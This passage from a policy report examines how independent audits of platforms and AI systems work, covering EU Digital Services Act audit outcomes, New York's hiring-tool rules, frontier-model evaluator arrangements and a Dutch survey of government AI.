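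Article 37 of that law requires each company to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, "at its own expense", in the words of Google's (2025) report on its own audit. The company chooses the auditor, who has a right to all relevant data, including data on algorithms. This is far more than an auditor in New York can demand. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the published report must contain a declaration of the auditor's interests, a description of the method and an opinion on whether the company complied. The opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative.

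KPMG, which carries out some of these audits itself, counted the opinions in the first two rounds.

| Opinion on individual obligations | Reports from 2024 | Reports from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the results of the individual checks. Of the 23 services in the second round, 19 received a negative overall opinion, one a positive opinion, and one a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram received none. Most of these 19 had passed the great majority of the individual checks, but failing a few obligations can be enough for a negative overall opinion. The most common failure concerned people who report illegal content. In 43% of the audit reports, the auditor gave a negative opinion on whether the service promptly told these people its decision and how to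 contest it.

The improvement from 72% to 79% is weak evidence that platforms became safer. The percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, including some of the most disputed ones. Four services were also new in the second round.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the first reports of the third round on 1 December, while others were still coming out. FTI Consulting, which audits the pornography site Pornhub, found for the second year in a row that the site did not comply with its duty to protect minors. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across the whole site, arguing that they would threaten adults' privacy and push users to less safe sites. The auditor rejected that argument, but only the Commission has the power to impose the checks.

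The AI chatbot ChatGPT will soon come under the same regime. The Commission added it to its list as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and it must meet the extra duties by the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Its audits will test compliance with platform law, not with the AI Act.

### Auditors without criteria of their own

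Many duties in the Digital Services Act are open-ended. For example, platforms must act against users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, but the law gives no number. The Commission's detailed rules do not help much, since the version on Eurlexa defines audit criteria as "the criteria against which the auditing organisation assesses compliance".

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors often filled this gap with the platform's own definitions. EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. Its report repeats the legal text as the audit criterion and adds "management's definition" where Meta had one. Meta defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. EY could check whether Facebook followed that rule, but did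 not assess whether the threshold was too high.

Such a check can uncover a company that breaks its own rules, but not one whose rules are too lax.

Holznagel also found little testing of algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY said it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithmic systems, partly because algorithms can contain biases and repeat errors.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked three duties that depend on algorithms. Two researchers read four of the first audit reports for the study.

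| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that YouTube separates minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without figures | Accepted the age that users state | Left the methods for determining age unexamined |
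| Use no sensitive data to target advertising | Checked that advertisers cannot select such data | Relied on contractual responsibility for the data | Tested whether the service blocks forbidden keywords |

The auditors used quite different evidence to assess the same duty. TikTok fared worst where its auditor admitted that it lacked evidence, while YouTube passed based on a claim of accuracy without a figure. If this pattern is general, companies look worse when their auditors admit gaps in the evidence than when their auditors are vague.

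Four reports are too few to establish that. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions, which may omit technical details, and they favour a different method, where auditors simulate users and record what the algorithm shows. They also describe their sample as all the published reports on major social media platforms from that round, whereas Holznagel counts eight such platforms. Their criticism still casts doubt on one of the successes in KPMG's figures. Negative opinions on recommendation systems fell to zero in the second round, from between 13% and 25% depending on the duty. The drop could reflect better systems, better paperwork or undemanding tests, and KPMG found that many reports did not consistently explain how the auditor had tested each duty.

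Auditors and platforms reasonably point out that an accounting firm has no authority to decide what a new law means, and that a court may later disagree with it. CCIA Europe (2023), a lobby group for technology companies, proposed that audits at first cover only duties with a yes-or-no answer and add the others as regulators and courts clarified them. KPMG also calls for more guidance on the duty to assess systemic risks. But under CCIA Europe's approach, auditors would have started with matters such as whether a contact address exists, and left the risks that justify the law until later. Auditors could instead state their own interpretation openly, so that others can dispute it. FTI Consulting did something like this when it applied published readability tests to the terms and conditions of X, formerly Twitter.

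### Can a company replace a critical auditor?

FTI Consulting's first audit of X is also the clearest test of auditors' independence. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) compares all 19 reports from the first round, 17 of which were produced by three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. FTI was the only auditor to give negative opinions on how a platform assesses and reduces systemic risks. It found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations and advertising affected those risks.

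X declined to carry out the recommendations, arguing that the Commission was already investigating the same duties and might interpret them differently. It hired a new auditor, BDO, for the second round.

BDO belongs to an industry group of accounting firms that advises auditors, in many cases, to give no opinion on a duty while the Commission is investigating it. The group explains that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. BDO followed the advice when it audited X. By KPMG's count, BDO gave X no negative opinions on individual duties, but it gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations.

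An investigation usually means that someone has already found signs of a problem, so the advice leads auditors to give no opinion where a second one would be most useful. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for such gaps, and in Facebook's case EY said that Meta had cooperated fully.

X's change of auditor does not prove that it wanted a milder verdict. Other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors from time to time to protect independence, and FTI's repeated criticism of Pornhub shows that an auditor can stay critical of the company that pays it. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds. But Article 37 does not prevent a company from replacing a critical auditor, and one such replacement is enough for other auditors to notice.

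New York's rules address a narrower kind of dependence. They bar anyone who helped develop, distribute or use a hiring tool from auditing it. They also bar auditors from working for the employer or vendor, or having a financial interest in either, during the audit. These rules exclude obvious conflicts, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has to please whoever awards it. An authority or a public fund could choose and pay the auditors, which would remove that incentive but make someone else responsible for the cost and for choosing well.

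### Audits of the companies that build the most powerful models

The newest audit arrangements concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. An Illinois law adopted in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such duty in any US state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

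Two developers have voluntarily given outsiders access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

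These evaluators may see far more than an accounting firm that checks documents, but they depend on an invitation that the company can decline to renew. Neither arrangement yet provides evidence of what mandatory audits achieve, because the Illinois audits have not begun and the others are voluntary.

### What organisations know about their own systems

An auditor can examine only the systems that an organisation knows it has and has kept records on. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems. They reported 433, according to the court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*. For more than half of these, they said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system performed as expected, in some cases because they had never set a goal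 for it.

Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. The total includes 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had stopped using, which mattered less. But even if all the registered systems were among the remaining 125 or so, the register would have covered fewer than one in five of them.

The survey relied on self-reporting, so it would have missed systems that nobody in the organisation thought of as AI. The organisations also seem to have judged success generously, saying that 58% of the systems they had abandoned had worked as well as expected or better. An organisation may have good reasons to drop a system that works, such as a lack of staff to develop it, but one that had no goal or test for the system can also overrate it in hindsight.

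The Netherlands Court of Audit drew particular attention to the fact that organisations rate the risk of their own AI systems. They classified most of them as "minimal risk". They have an incentive to choose a lower rating because it means fewer requirements under the AI Act. The survey does not show how many ratings were wrong, but about two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, so many of the low ratings were probably right. The Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, called for some form of outside control over the ratings.

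Companies that supply general-purpose models also disclose less than an auditor would want. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, scores model developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens to their models after release. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test. A high score shows only that a company disclosed information, not that the information is accurate. A software company that builds a hiring tool on one of these models needs much of this information for its own technical documentation.

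### Scope, records and enforcement

These audit duties produced weak results for different reasons, and the AI Act deals with some of them better than others.

Narrow scope did the most harm in New York, where an employer can avoid the law by describing a tool's score as one factor among several. The AI Act should make this harder because it classifies a system by the provider's intended purpose, regardless of how much weight an employer gives the score. But providers still classify their own systems, and they have the same incentive that the Dutch auditors found in government.

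Registration would also help only partly if someone repeated the New York study in Europe in 2028. Researchers could count the hiring tools in the EU database but could not tell which of 391 private employers used one, because private employers do not have to register. An employer that had told applicants nothing might be breaking the law or might not use a tool, as in New York.

Poor records are the problem the AI Act addresses most directly. Local Law 144 does not require vendors to document their tools or employers to keep logs, and many Dutch organisations could not say whether their systems worked. The AI Act's duties on documentation, logs and monitoring should help with both problems, but they do not require anyone to collect the sensitive data that bias tests need. An auditor in Europe could therefore find far more than 9% of applicants recorded as "unknown".

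Enforcement is the least certain of the three. European authorities will have stronger powers than New York's consumer department and can act without waiting for a complaint, which matters if applicants complain as rarely as they did in New York. However, the Act sets no minimum number of inspections, and some countries have been slow to name an authority. The Comptroller's audit also suggests that counting inspections would not be enough, since the city reviewed 32 companies but missed most of what the state's auditors found.

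Undefined criteria and dependent auditors do not fit neatly under any of these causes. Harmonised standards could supply criteria for the AI Act, if they arrive in time and are specific enough. For hiring tools, the Act does not require an independent auditor, so it avoids the question of who should choose and pay one. The software company assesses itself, without an outside auditor like the critical one X could replace after one report.
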